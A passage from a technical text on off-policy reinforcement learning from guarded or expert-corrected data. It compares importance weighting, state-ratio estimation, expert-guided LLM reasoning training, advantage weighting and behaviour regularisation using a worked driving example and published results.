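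$$\pi_{\bar\rho}(a|s) = \frac{\min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(a|s),\,\pi(a|s)\big)}{\sum_b \min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(b|s),\,\pi(b|s)\big)}$$

At the road's edge, the result depends heavily on the cap:

| Cap $\bar\rho$ | How often the evaluated policy keeps straight | Its value | Mean squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | −0.8 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 50% | −4.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 67% | −6.3 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 80% | −7.8 | 16 |

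IMPALA capped the importance ratios at 1. Its data came from slightly older versions of the learner, so the ratios stayed near 1 and the cap did little harm. With the same cap, V-trace would give a guarded learner that leaves the road on four visits in five the value of one that leaves it on one visit in six. If the expert never keeps straight, V-trace gives the learner the value of a perfect driver, whatever the cap.

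Peng and colleagues list V-trace among the known remedies for data like theirs. EGPO doesn't use it, because its critic learns from one-step targets. EGPO adds a penalty that lowers the critic's value estimates for the learner's actions.

### Ratios of state distributions

A product of action ratios depends on every action along the path. If an expert nudges the car five times and the car ends up where it would have been anyway, the product still includes a ratio for each nudge. The ratio of state distributions, $w(s) = d_\pi(s)/d_\mu(s)$, depends only on the state the car reaches, so in this case it would be close to 1.

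If all visits count equally, the ratios on the road with three edges are 2.3, 0.48 and 0.10. Weighting each record by $w(s)\,\rho(s,a)$ corrects both the state shift and the action shift, without a product that grows with the length of the drive. But nobody has records of the learner driving alone, so the program has to infer $w$ from the guarded records.

DualDICE, which Nachum and colleagues published in 2019, does this with a change of variables. For a state-action pair that makes up a share $p$ of the data and a share $q$ of the learner's own experience, the expression $\tfrac12 p x^2 - q x$ is lowest at $x = q/p$, the wanted ratio. Minimising this over all pairs would give every ratio, but the second term needs the unknown $q$. DualDICE therefore writes $x$ as a difference between one step and the next:

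$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu(s',a')\right], \qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s')$$

When we average this over a drive by the learner, what each step subtracts the next step adds back, and only the start remains. The objective becomes

$$\min_\nu\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[x(s,a)^2\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\;a_0\sim\pi}\left[\nu(s_0,a_0)\right]$$

DualDICE needs only stored transitions, starting states and fresh samples of the learner's actions. It doesn't need the probabilities of the expert's actions or of a takeover, which is an advantage when the expert is a person. In practice, the inner expectation turns training into a minimax problem over two networks, which can be unstable. Later related methods include GenDICE, which also handles undiscounted returns, and GradientDICE, which is designed to converge more reliably. None of these methods can supply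 a ratio for a state or action that is missing from the data.

Islam and colleagues judged in 2019 that state corrections often did not scale to continuous control with deep networks. They proposed penalizing the difference between two estimated state distributions, one for the whole buffer and one for the most recent steps. The second is used as an approximation of the learner's own state distribution. Under a guard, the most recent steps are guarded too, so this approximation would hide much of the shift that the penalty is meant to reduce.

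### Whose probability belongs in the denominator?

The buffer marks who was in control, so each weight can divide the learner's action probability by the expert's for takeovers and by the learner's own for the rest. These weights overrate the learner at the road's edge. The learner's 20 records have a weight of 1, the expert's 76 recoveries have a weight of $0.2/0.95 = 0.21$, and its four crashes have a weight of $0.8/0.05 = 16$, which gives a weighted average of −6.04. The average weight is exactly 1, so the earlier warning sign is missing.

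The error comes from the learner's 20 records, which are not a fair sample of its policy because the switch let only good proposals through. The denominator has to be the action's probability under the mixture $\mu$. Dividing by the expert's probability is valid only for the takeover records, so a designer who does this has to discard the learner's steps.

In EGPO, the mixture can be computed. The program could draw a few hundred proposals from the learner, count how many the switch rejects and put the result into the equation for $\mu$. It should store the result with the record, because the learner's policy soon changes.

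Projection causes another problem by putting many executed actions exactly on the safety limit. A continuous policy has zero probability of choosing any exact value, so the importance ratio for these actions is zero and the weighting discards their records.

Language models that operate software face a similar difficulty, because the environment may convert the model's text into one of a few permitted actions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the exact probability of the executed action is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would lead to it, and there are too many of these to list. The baselines it tests instead use the probability of one standard wording, so their ratios are approximate.

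With a human expert, neither the action probabilities nor the switch is known. A program can instead fit a single model to all executed actions, which estimates $\mu$ directly. Small errors in the probabilities of rare actions then change the result a lot. If the fitted model assigns a probability of 0.02 to keeping straight, instead of 0.04, the estimate of the learner's average becomes −15.8. If it assigns 0.08, the estimate becomes −3.8. Errors of this size are easy to make with only four crashes in 100 records.

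Even a learner's own samples can have inaccurate denominators. Language-model training often generates text with separate, faster software, whose probabilities differ slightly from those of the network being trained. *Advantage Matching* (2026) tracked the ratio between the two over whole solutions and found that its average deviated from 1. If the probabilities were right and the coverage complete, the long-run average would be 1 even when the policies differed. The deviation therefore means that the probabilities are wrong, the coverage is incomplete, or the batches are too small to contain the rare large weights, as in the five-step example.

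### Language models that learn from expert solutions

Much recent work that combines expert data with importance ratios trains language models to solve maths problems. The state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), off-policy methods in this field use policy gradients with importance ratios, while off-policy critics, the standard choice in robotics, remain unexplored.

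The usual algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of solutions to each question. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If all the solutions fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In that case, the model can learn from a correct solution written by a stronger model.

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this kind called LUFFY. The learner is a model with 7 billion parameters, and each group contains seven of its solutions and one by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. If only the expert's solution is correct, the average reward in the group is 1/8, so the expert's solution has an advantage of 7/8 and each of the learner's has −1/8. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the expert's solution has no effect.

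The ratio for an expert token should be the learner's probability divided by the expert's. In LUFFY, Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability to 1. This lets them use existing collections of solutions and avoids comparing probabilities from two models that split text into different tokens. However, *RePO* (2026) attributes instability in LUFFY, especially on hard problems, to forcing the expert's text into the learner's vocabulary.

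With a denominator of 1, the ratio no longer corrects a mismatch, because an expert that writes every token with certainty has only one solution per question, and the data can't represent anything else the learner might write. The ratio instead sets how strongly the learner imitates. Ordinary imitation follows the gradient $\nabla\log\pi$ for each expert token, while the ratio follows $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which multiplies the same step by the learner's own probability. A token to which the learner gives a probability of 1% therefore has a hundredth of the effect it has in ordinary imitation. *GFT* (2026) starts from imitation and rewrites it as a policy gradient on the learner's own samples. Only an exact copy of the expert's solution contributes to that gradient, with a weight of one divided by the learner's probability of writing it.

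The plain ratio helped the learner little. Yan and colleagues found that it soon became more certain of the expert tokens it already considered likely, ignored the unlikely ones and explored less. They replaced the ratio $x$ with $x/(x+0.1)$, which shifts the emphasis towards unlikely tokens, and removed the usual clipping from the learner's own tokens. Average scores on six maths benchmarks were:

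| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learner's solutions only | 45.5 |
| With expert solutions, plain ratio | 44.4 |
| With reshaped ratio | 47.8 |
| With reshaped ratio and no clipping of the learner's tokens | 50.1 |

Without expert solutions, the same reshaping lowered the score to 42.0, and removing the clipping lowered it to 44.9. The gain therefore depends on the expert solutions as well as the weighting.

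Later methods use other weights. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several and concludes that all of them are essentially softened imitation. The table converts the weight formulas to a common scale, on which plain imitation is 1. Methods that use an advantage multiply it by these weights.

| Method | Learner's probability 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
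| Ratio with denominator 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| LUFFY, reshaped | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| CHORD | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| MOER | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

LUFFY gives a token about the same weight whether the learner assigns it a probability of 1% or 90%. CHORD gives the most weight to tokens with a probability near 50%. MOER uses a constant weight and reduces it only for tokens with a probability below 10%. Zhong and colleagues tested the different formulas in their system, which averaged 49.1 on the maths benchmarks with their weights, 48.9 with CHORD's and 48.2 with LUFFY's.

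### Starting from part of an expert's solution

An expert can also write only the beginning of a solution and leave the learner to finish it. This resembles a partial demonstration, except that the expert goes first instead of stepping in after a mistake. The training method must then specify how to treat the expert's tokens and the learner's continuation.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, train on both the expert prefix and the learner's continuation. In their method, Prefix-RFT, one of the eight solutions to each question starts with an expert prefix, which tends to get shorter during training. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so the learner imitates the prefix more strongly if it leads to a better result than the learner's other attempts. Only the 20% of prefix tokens where the learner is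 most uncertain contribute to the update, each at full weight.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 51.8 |
| All prefix tokens contribute | 45.7 |
| No prefix tokens contribute | 45.4 |
| Small constant weight on the prefix | 43.8 |
| All eight solutions start from the same prefix, which is not trained on | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without prefixes | 45.5 |

The selection matters because expert tokens can dominate the update. In the first 25 steps, the average gradient was 0.44 when all prefix tokens contributed and 0.23 when none did. Huang and colleagues also tried selecting a random 20% of tokens and the 20% where the learner was most certain, and both did worse.

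In this experiment, a prefix that served only as context was useless, but Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained large gains from such prefixes in *Reuse your FLOPs*. Their method, PrefixRL, masks the expert tokens so they contribute nothing to the gradient. The learner trains only on its own continuations, so every action it learns from has an importance ratio of about 1. The "expert" in the main experiments is the same base model, which tried each problem until it succeeded. Prefixes from a different model worked about as well.

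Setlur and colleagues also tested importance weighting. They considered a single weight for the whole solution too noisy, so they gave each token its own clipped weight, which introduces bias. The gradients still varied much more than with PrefixRL, and their size spiked at one point, a sign of unstable training. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, PrefixRL raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 38.2% to 61.3%.

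Training on easier, prefixed problems could in principle produce a policy that does badly on the original ones. Setlur and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same if every prefix comes from a correct solution and the learner's network can represent a policy that writes all these solutions. Such a policy would get full marks on both the original and the prefixed problems, so any policy that maximises the combined score must do so too. The theorem does not establish whether training finds such a policy.

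The two teams' results conflict, and nobody has tested which of the differences between their experiments matters. Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems that the learner had failed 512 times in a row, and three quarters of their training problems had prefixes. Huang and colleagues used about 46,000 problems of mixed difficulty. They also compared continuations with unaided attempts in the same group, so a continuation could get credit for the prefix's help.

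*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) supports masking on hard problems. The researchers add part of a solution from a human or another reliable source to the question and instruct the learner to build on it, but never train on the added text. The learner solved up to 58% of problems at the first attempt on standard competition benchmarks, compared with 48% before training. They describe this as learning from the learner's own actions in states someone else reached. A guarded car also learns this way when the instructor hands back control, because it then acts from a state the instructor reached.

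Those states are still a source of shift. Zhong and colleagues argue that a continuation after an expert prefix is effectively off-policy, because the learner would rarely have reached that point from the question alone. They found that the learner gave much lower probabilities to the tokens in its continuations than to the tokens in its unaided solutions. MOER also replaces any failed continuation with the expert's full solution, so the remaining continuations are a biased selection.

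An exact correction for the original question would weight each continuation by the ratio for its prefix. If the learner gives each of 100 prefix tokens a probability of 0.9 and the expert's probability is treated as 1, the weight is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, which would remove almost everything the prefix was meant to contribute. MOER instead applies its softened imitation weights to the continuation too. Treating the continuation as ordinary learner data lowered the average score only from 49.1 to 48.9, though solutions became excessively long late in training. Keeping the failed continuations lowered the score more, to 46.2, and training eventually collapsed.

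Differences of a few tenths of a point between methods are small compared with the differences between laboratories' results for the same method. Zhong and colleagues reran the competing methods with the same base model and training data. LUFFY scored 48.4 instead of the published 50.1, and Prefix-RFT scored 44.3 instead of 51.8, below the average of 45.5 for reinforcement learning without an expert. All three papers report identical scores for that baseline on every benchmark, so its average probably comes from a single training run.

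## What does advantage weighting do instead?

Advantage weighting imitates the guarded data selectively, giving more weight to actions that did better than average in their state. Unlike importance weighting, it does not make the data resemble the learner's own driving, including its mistakes. Peng and colleagues mention advantage weighting as a possible remedy for the shift in EGPO's data, although they chose a different one.

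### From a constraint to a weight

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derive the weights from the improvement that a new policy $\pi$ would bring over the data policy $\mu$. Let $J$ be a policy's average return. On average, the advantage $A^\mu(s_t,a_t)$ equals $r_t + \gamma V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t)$, so when we add up the discounted advantages along a drive by $\pi$, the values of neighbouring steps cancel. Only the return and the value of the starting state remain:

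$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{drives by }\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

At the road's edge, the guarded car averages 0.56, so steering back has an advantage of 0.44 and keeping straight has one of −10.56. For the unguarded learner, the formula gives $0.2 \times 0.44 + 0.8 \times (-10.56) = -8.36$, which matches the difference $-7.8 - 0.56$.

To maximise this sum exactly, the program would need the states that $\pi$ visits, but the buffer holds only those that $\mu$ visited. The method uses the recorded states instead. That is a good approximation only while $\pi$ acts much like $\mu$, so the method also limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

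$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,A^\mu(s,a)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\Big] \le \epsilon$$

Let $\beta$ be the multiplier for this limit, and let $\alpha_s$ make the probabilities in each state sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to $\pi(a|s)$ is zero:

$$A^\mu(s,a) - \beta\left(\log\pi(a|s) - \log\mu(a|s) + 1\right) - \alpha_s = 0$$

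Solving for $\pi$ gives the data policy multiplied by the exponential of the advantage, with $Z(s)$ as the normalising constant:

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\mu(a|s)\,\exp\left(\frac{A^\mu(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

The multiplier $\beta$ is called the temperature. A tighter limit means a higher temperature and a policy closer to the data. The last step fits a network $\pi_\theta$ to this solution by weighted imitation:

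$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{A^\mu(s,a)}{\beta}\right)\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\right]$$

Plain imitation is the same formula with every weight equal to 1. The probability $\mu(a|s)$ no longer appears, because the buffer already contains each action as often as $\mu$ chose it. The program therefore doesn't need the expert's action probabilities or a formula for the switch, which is convenient when the expert is a person. State shift remains, since all the training states come from guarded drives.

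### How much do the weights change?

At temperature 10, each record of steering back has weight $e^{0.044} = 1.045$, and each record of keeping straight has weight $e^{-1.056} = 0.348$. In 100 visits, the 96 recoveries count as 100.3 records and the 4 crashes as 1.4, so the fitted policy steers back 98.6% of the time. Driving alone, it would average 0.85, compared with −7.8 for the learner before the update.

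Most of this improvement comes from the guard. The guarded car already steered back on 96% of visits, and plain imitation would copy that. The learner alone steers back once for every four times it keeps straight, which is odds of 1 to 4. The guard raises those odds to 24 to 1, a factor of 96, and the weights then raise them to 72 to 1, a factor of 3. The same weights applied to data from the unguarded learner would raise the rate of steering back only from 20% to 43%.

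### Three ways to estimate the advantage

The formula uses an advantage for every record, and the main methods differ in how they compute it. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) fits a state value $V$ to the returns in the buffer and subtracts it from the return that followed each action. In practice, it blends these returns with bootstrapped estimates to reduce noise. Its values estimate the guarded car's returns, including the effect of any help later in the drive.

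*AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced the advantage-weighted actor-critic, which trains a critic by bootstrapping and uses the learner's own next action in the target. Each advantage compares the value of a recorded action with the average value of the actions the learner would currently choose. Early in training, the critic may still have to evaluate actions that aren't in the data, but this risk shrinks as the actor learns to imitate the buffer.

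Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids such actions altogether. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, fit $V$ to the critic's values for recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\right|\,u^2\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the ordinary average. With $\tau = 0.7$, an action whose value is above $V$ gets 7/3 the weight of one equally far below, so $V$ settles above the average, at a value called an expectile. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action. The critic then trains towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, which doesn't use any action chosen by the learner. Because $Q$ averages over what happens after an action before $V$ is fitted, a lucky outcome doesn't make a poor action look good.

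At the road's edge with $\tau = 0.7$, the pulls balance when $0.7 \times 0.96\,(1-V) = 0.3 \times 0.04\,(V+10)$, so $V = 0.81$. If every method had accurate estimates, they would compare as follows before the first update, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Method | Comparison point | Its value at the edge | Advantage of steering back | Value one step earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWR | Average in the buffer | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.504 |
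| AWAC | Learner's own average | −7.8 | 8.8 | −7.02 |
| IQL | Upper expectile of recorded actions | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.73 |

All three would still fit a policy that steers back 98.6% of the time at temperature 10, because changing the comparison point multiplies every weight within a state by the same factor. The estimates one step earlier do differ, and they determine whether approaching the edge looks worthwhile.

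None of the original experiments involved takeovers, but each tested learning from mixed data. Peng, Kumar and colleagues compared AWR with standard methods on simulated robots. On a four-legged robot, AWR reached an average return of 5,067, compared with 5,909 for SAC and 181 for reward-weighted regression, an older method that weights actions by their return. On a humanoid, AWR reached 4,996 and SAC 8,048. AWR was more useful when it could not collect new data. Trained only on a million recorded steps from another agent, it performed about as well as that agent or better.

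Nair and colleagues designed AWAC to start from recordings and then keep improving. For a simulated five-fingered hand, they combined 25 human demonstrations with 500 attempts by a policy that imitated them. AWAC learned to rotate a pen in 120,000 further steps, the equivalent of 20 minutes of practice. Other off-policy methods given the same recordings largely failed at two harder tasks, opening a door and moving a ball, within the time tested.

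IQL did much better than AWAC when no single recording showed a good route. On six maze data sets for a simulated four-legged robot, Kostrikov and colleagues report a combined score of 378 out of 600 for IQL and 108 for AWAC. A learner succeeds in these mazes by joining useful parts of different journeys. Partial demonstrations begin and end in the middle of a drive, so the learner may likewise need to connect its own good approach from one drive with the expert's recovery from another. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still computes its advantages with IQL's value function.

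### Missing actions, low temperatures and wrong critics

An action with no records can't gain weight, whatever value the critic estimates for it. If the expert never keeps straight, the fitted policy steers back every time, even if the critic values keeping straight at 3. This protects the actor from extrapolation error, but it also prevents the actor from improving beyond the recorded choices. If the expert always stops the learner from overtaking, the policy won't learn to overtake at any temperature.

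The protection weakens when the policy is a simple network. If half the recorded corrections pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a Gaussian policy fitted to them can average the two and steer into the obstacle. Blending the learner's action with a safe controller's carries the same danger.

For actions that do appear in the data, the critic's errors matter more as the temperature falls. The table gives the share of visits on which the fitted policy steers back, first with correct values and then with a critic that still rates keeping straight at 3 despite the four crashes:

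| Temperature | Correct critic | Wrong critic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.4% | 95.9% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 95.2% |
| 1 | Almost 100% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | Almost 100% | 30.5% |

At a high temperature, the policy stays close to the guarded data, so the critic's quality has little effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong critic makes the policy learn mainly from four crashes.

Even unbiased errors become a problem at low temperatures. Suppose a large buffer contains many equally good corrections, and the errors in their estimated advantages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. At temperature 10, 100 weighted records are about as informative as 99 equally weighted ones. At temperature 1 that number falls to 37, and at 0.5 to about 2, so the learner copies a few records whose advantages were overestimated by chance. Kostrikov and colleagues cap each weight at 100 to limit this.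 Their maze experiments used a temperature of 0.1, so every record with an advantage above 0.46 received the maximum weight. Nair and colleagues list choosing how tightly to constrain the policy as an open difficulty.

The age of the data also matters, because the limit ties the policy to everything in the buffer. Peng, Kumar and colleagues tried AWR with buffers of 5,000 to 500,000 steps. Small buffers could make training unstable, while large ones made it steadier but slower, because the limit kept the policy close to old actions. In a guarded buffer, those old actions include corrections of mistakes the learner no longer makes.

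### Why a good correction earns little advantage

Steering back is worth 11 more than keeping straight, so its advantage over the average record is 11 times the share of records that keep straight. This advantage shrinks as the guard catches more bad proposals. With the current guard, the share is 4% and the advantage is 0.44. If the switch missed half of the bad proposals, the share would be 42% and the advantage would be 4.62. With a perfect guard, every record steers back, so the advantage is zero and the weight is 1.

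A step on an empty, straight road also has an advantage near zero, because all the recorded actions there are about equally good. At temperature 10, AWR therefore gives a rescue only 4.5% more weight than an uneventful step, although the learner would crash without the rescue and hardly needs the uneventful step.

AWAC compares each action with the learner's own average, which helps for a while. Steering back then has an advantage of 8.8 and a weight of 2.41, and the weight of keeping straight rises by the same factor of 2.3. The best policy at the edge stays the same, but the edge counts for more when training a network that can't fit every state equally well. This kind of rescaling can matter a lot in practice. Removing $V(s)$ from AWR's exponent also just rescales all the weights within each state, and Peng, Kumar and colleagues found that it noticeably worsened performance. AWAC's extra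 emphasis on the edge disappears as the learner improves. Once the learner steers back 98.6% of the time, the advantage of steering back is down to 0.15.

### Weighting by who acted

A simpler way to emphasise corrections is to weight each record by its source. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) do this with intervention-weighted regression in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*. The method stores human and robot steps separately and draws equal numbers of each for every training batch. People tend to take over where a task demands precision, such as inserting a pod into a coffee machine, so the timing of their interventions indicates which states need more practice. The robot's own steps stay in the training data to keep its behaviour from changing abruptly and producing new kinds of mistakes.

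The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks. With one operator, a robot arm threaded a rod through a ring in 87.3% of attempts, compared with 74.7% when it trained on the same kinds of data without balancing and 75.3% with HG-DAgger, which discards the robot's steps. With three operators, the coffee task gave 87.5% against 69.6% for HG-DAgger. Better recordings don't explain the gain, because the method reached 87.3% and 85.6% when Mandlekar and colleagues trained it on the data collected for HG-DAgger. (All these figures use the best checkpoint of each run, which flatters every method somewhat.)

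Source weights change how much each state counts in training, while advantage weights favor good actions over bad ones within a state. If takeovers fill 27% of all steps, as in Li and colleagues' driving experiments, balanced batches give each expert step a weight of 1.85 and each learner step a weight of 0.68. The 100 records from the road's edge then count as 162, compared with 102 under AWR, so that state has far more influence on the fitted policy. But the expert's four crashes also gain weight, and the fitted policy steers back 95.4% of the time, slightly less often than in the data.

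In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) argue that learned advantages are a poor fit for robots working under human supervision. They found that offline reinforcement learning methods struggled to learn useful values from the recorded episodes, which all end in success because human operators rescue every failing attempt. Their system, Sirius, sorts the data into human demonstrations, takeovers, ordinary robot steps and the robot steps just before a takeover. It gives takeovers a high weight and the steps just before them a low one.

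Return-based advantages can easily fail to reveal the problem with those earlier steps. One step before the road's edge, AWR's values include the guard's later help, so AWR favors driving on over taking the detour, which is worth 0. That preference is dangerous unless the learner also masters the rescue. Sirius gives less weight to the steps leading up to the rescue, without needing a value estimate. Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than those of existing methods, including offline reinforcement learning and interactive imitation.

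*OopsieRecover* (2026) also treats a fixed number of steps before each takeover as evidence of the behaviour that went wrong, and separates them from the human's correction. The length of this window is a guess, since the same operator may take more or less time to react to the same failure. Source weighting also relies on the human being right, which was often not true in *Q-OIL*.

### RECAP and its forced labels

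*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its method, RECAP, developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trains a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A second network predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds, and RECAP uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each recorded action.

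RECAP turns the advantage into a label instead of a weight. If it exceeds a threshold, the training input contains the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The model learns to imitate all the actions, good and bad, together with their labels. At work, it always receives the positive label. By Bayes' rule, the resulting policy is again a reweighted data policy:

$$\pi(a\,|\,s,\text{positive}) = \mu(a|s)\,\frac{p(\text{positive}\,|\,s,a)}{p(\text{positive}\,|\,s)}$$

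RECAP makes an exception for human corrections, labeling every one positive regardless of its estimated advantage. Amin and colleagues found this useful and consider it reasonable if experts always correct well. They also warn that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent corrections, and that taking over disrupts the task. They therefore rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own practice to improve details such as speed.

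At the road's edge, forced labels remove the benefit of the advantage estimates. All 80 takeover steps become positive, including the four crashes, as do the learner's 20 recoveries. The label then no longer separates good steps from bad, and the policy steers back 96% of the time, as in plain imitation. Correct labels with a threshold of zero would have produced 100%. But the label is easy to get wrong, because a good correction has an advantage of only 0.44. If estimation errors had a standard deviation of 1, a third of the good corrections would be labeled negative, and the positive policy would lose those examples. Forcing the labels keeps them, but the policy also copies the expert's mistakes.

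Adding data from the robot's own work more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso making and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. RECAP also completed more tasks per hour than AWR when both trained on the same T-shirt and shorts data. AWR succeeded reasonably often but produced slower policies, and Amin and colleagues object that AWR largely ignores low-weight data. This comparison doesn't show which method handles takeovers better, because the robot collected those data without human corrections. For box assembly, each round combined 600 autonomous attempts with 360 that included interventions, and the number of boxes per hour doubled after two rounds. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections or of their forced labels.

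The later *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which trains humanoid robots for shops, sets its threshold so that 40% of the data count as positive, but still follows the rule of labelling every human correction positive. *RePO-VLA* (2026) includes a comparison with the labelling part of RECAP, but the two use different recordings. RePO-VLA deliberately puts the robot into trouble and records how a person gets it out, while the RECAP version collects ordinary attempts, in which severe failures are rarer. *RePO-VLA* concludes that neither result proves one method better.

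*SimPT* (2026) addresses the quality of the labels. RECAP fits its value network to the same recordings that it then labels, so the network can memorise how each episode ended. SimPT splits the recordings into five parts, labels each part with a network trained on the other four, and smooths the predictions over time. Both versions trained on 1,672 recordings, 802 of which included human interventions. With the new labels, the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 test scenarios, including all 18 that it solved with the original ones.

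## What does behaviour regularisation gain and cost?

Behaviour regularisation keeps the learner near its data by adding an explicit penalty to the ordinary actor-critic algorithm, whereas advantage weighting does so implicitly. The actor can still choose an action outside the data if the critic's value for it is high enough. A designer can put the penalty in the actor's objective or in the critic's values, and must also decide which policy the learner should stay close to. Under a guard, that policy can be the expert or the mixed behaviour policy, and the choice matters most once the learner drives better than the expert.

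### A penalty on the policy

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added one term to the actor's objective in TD3, where the actor outputs a single action $\pi(s)$ for each state:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\left[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{2.5}{\text{average of } |Q(s,a)|}$$

The $Q$ term moves the actor towards actions with high estimated values, and the squared distance pulls it back towards the recorded action. Copying recorded actions directly is called behaviour cloning, which is the "BC" in TD3+BC. Dividing the $Q$ term by the average size of the critic's values keeps the two terms in balance when the rewards are rescaled. TD3 also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, reduces overestimation even without the imitation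 term.

Suppose the recorded steering in some state averages 0.4 of full lock to the left, and the critic's estimate rises by 1 for every unit of extra steering. Without the penalty, the actor would go to full lock. With the penalty, if the critic's values average 5 in size, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the objective peaks at $0.4 + 0.5/2 = 0.65$. The penalty limits the steering by the same amount whether or not the critic is right. This may prevent a skid if the upward trend is an extrapolation error, but it stops the learner from using firmer steering when that really is better.

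Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on 15 sets of recordings from three simulated robots, with scores scaled so that an expert gets about 100 on each. Its scores totalled 979, compared with 595 for pure imitation and 764 for conservative Q-learning, which penalises the critic instead. Training took 39 minutes, while conservative Q-learning took over four hours. Changing the constant from 2.5 to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, but values of 1 and 4 lowered performance on some tasks. However, every offline method they examined, including their own, produced policies whose worst test episodes were far below their average, so an average return can hide failures that matter in a car.

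Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more general framework called BRAC. It penalises any chosen measure of difference $D$ between the learner's policy and the data policy, with a weight $\eta$. The actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \eta\,D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\mu(\cdot|s)\big)$$

The designer can also subtract the penalty inside the critic's target:

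$$y = r + \gamma\Big(Q(s',a') - \eta\,D\big(\pi(\cdot|s'),\,\mu(\cdot|s')\big)\Big)$$

At the road's edge, the KL divergence between the original learner and the guarded data is 2.08. With $\eta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalised target one step earlier is $0.9 \times (-7.8 - 2.08) = -8.89$. A penalty on the actor alone would leave the target at −7.02. Penalising the target therefore also discourages the learner from heading for states where it would later depart from the data.

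Wu and colleagues found little difference between the two versions, but *FOCAL* (2020) found one when a single learner had to handle several related tasks. On complex tasks, penalising the target often required an extremely high weight, which produced huge negative values and exploding gradients. Penalising only the actor kept the values realistic. However, *BRAC+* (2021) proves that the critic's values can diverge even with a penalty on the actor, and adds a penalty on the critic's slope.

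Wu and colleagues define the data policy as the distribution of actions in the data, even if several policies produced them. In a guarded buffer, this is the mixed behaviour policy $\mu$. TD3+BC also keeps the learner close to the mixture, because it applies its squared-distance penalty to every record. To keep the learner close to the expert instead, a designer would apply the penalty only to takeover records.

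BRAC usually has to fit a model of the data policy first. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids this by comparing the learner's action with the one recorded in the same state, in both the actor and the critic. With a guard, the critic's penalty needs the next executed action as well as the next state.

Another drawback of behaviour regularisation is that the penalty weight has to be chosen. Wu and colleagues compared a fixed weight with one that adjusted itself to keep the learner within a set distance of the data. The adjustable weight kept rising because the learner almost never stayed within that distance, and the fixed weight did modestly better. But they chose the fixed weight by testing five values in the simulator, and testing each value on a real car would mean letting the learner drive without a safeguard.

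### A penalty on the critic

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) makes the critic pessimistic about actions that the learner prefers and the data lack. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty with weight $b$ to the usual squared error. In a single state, the critic minimises

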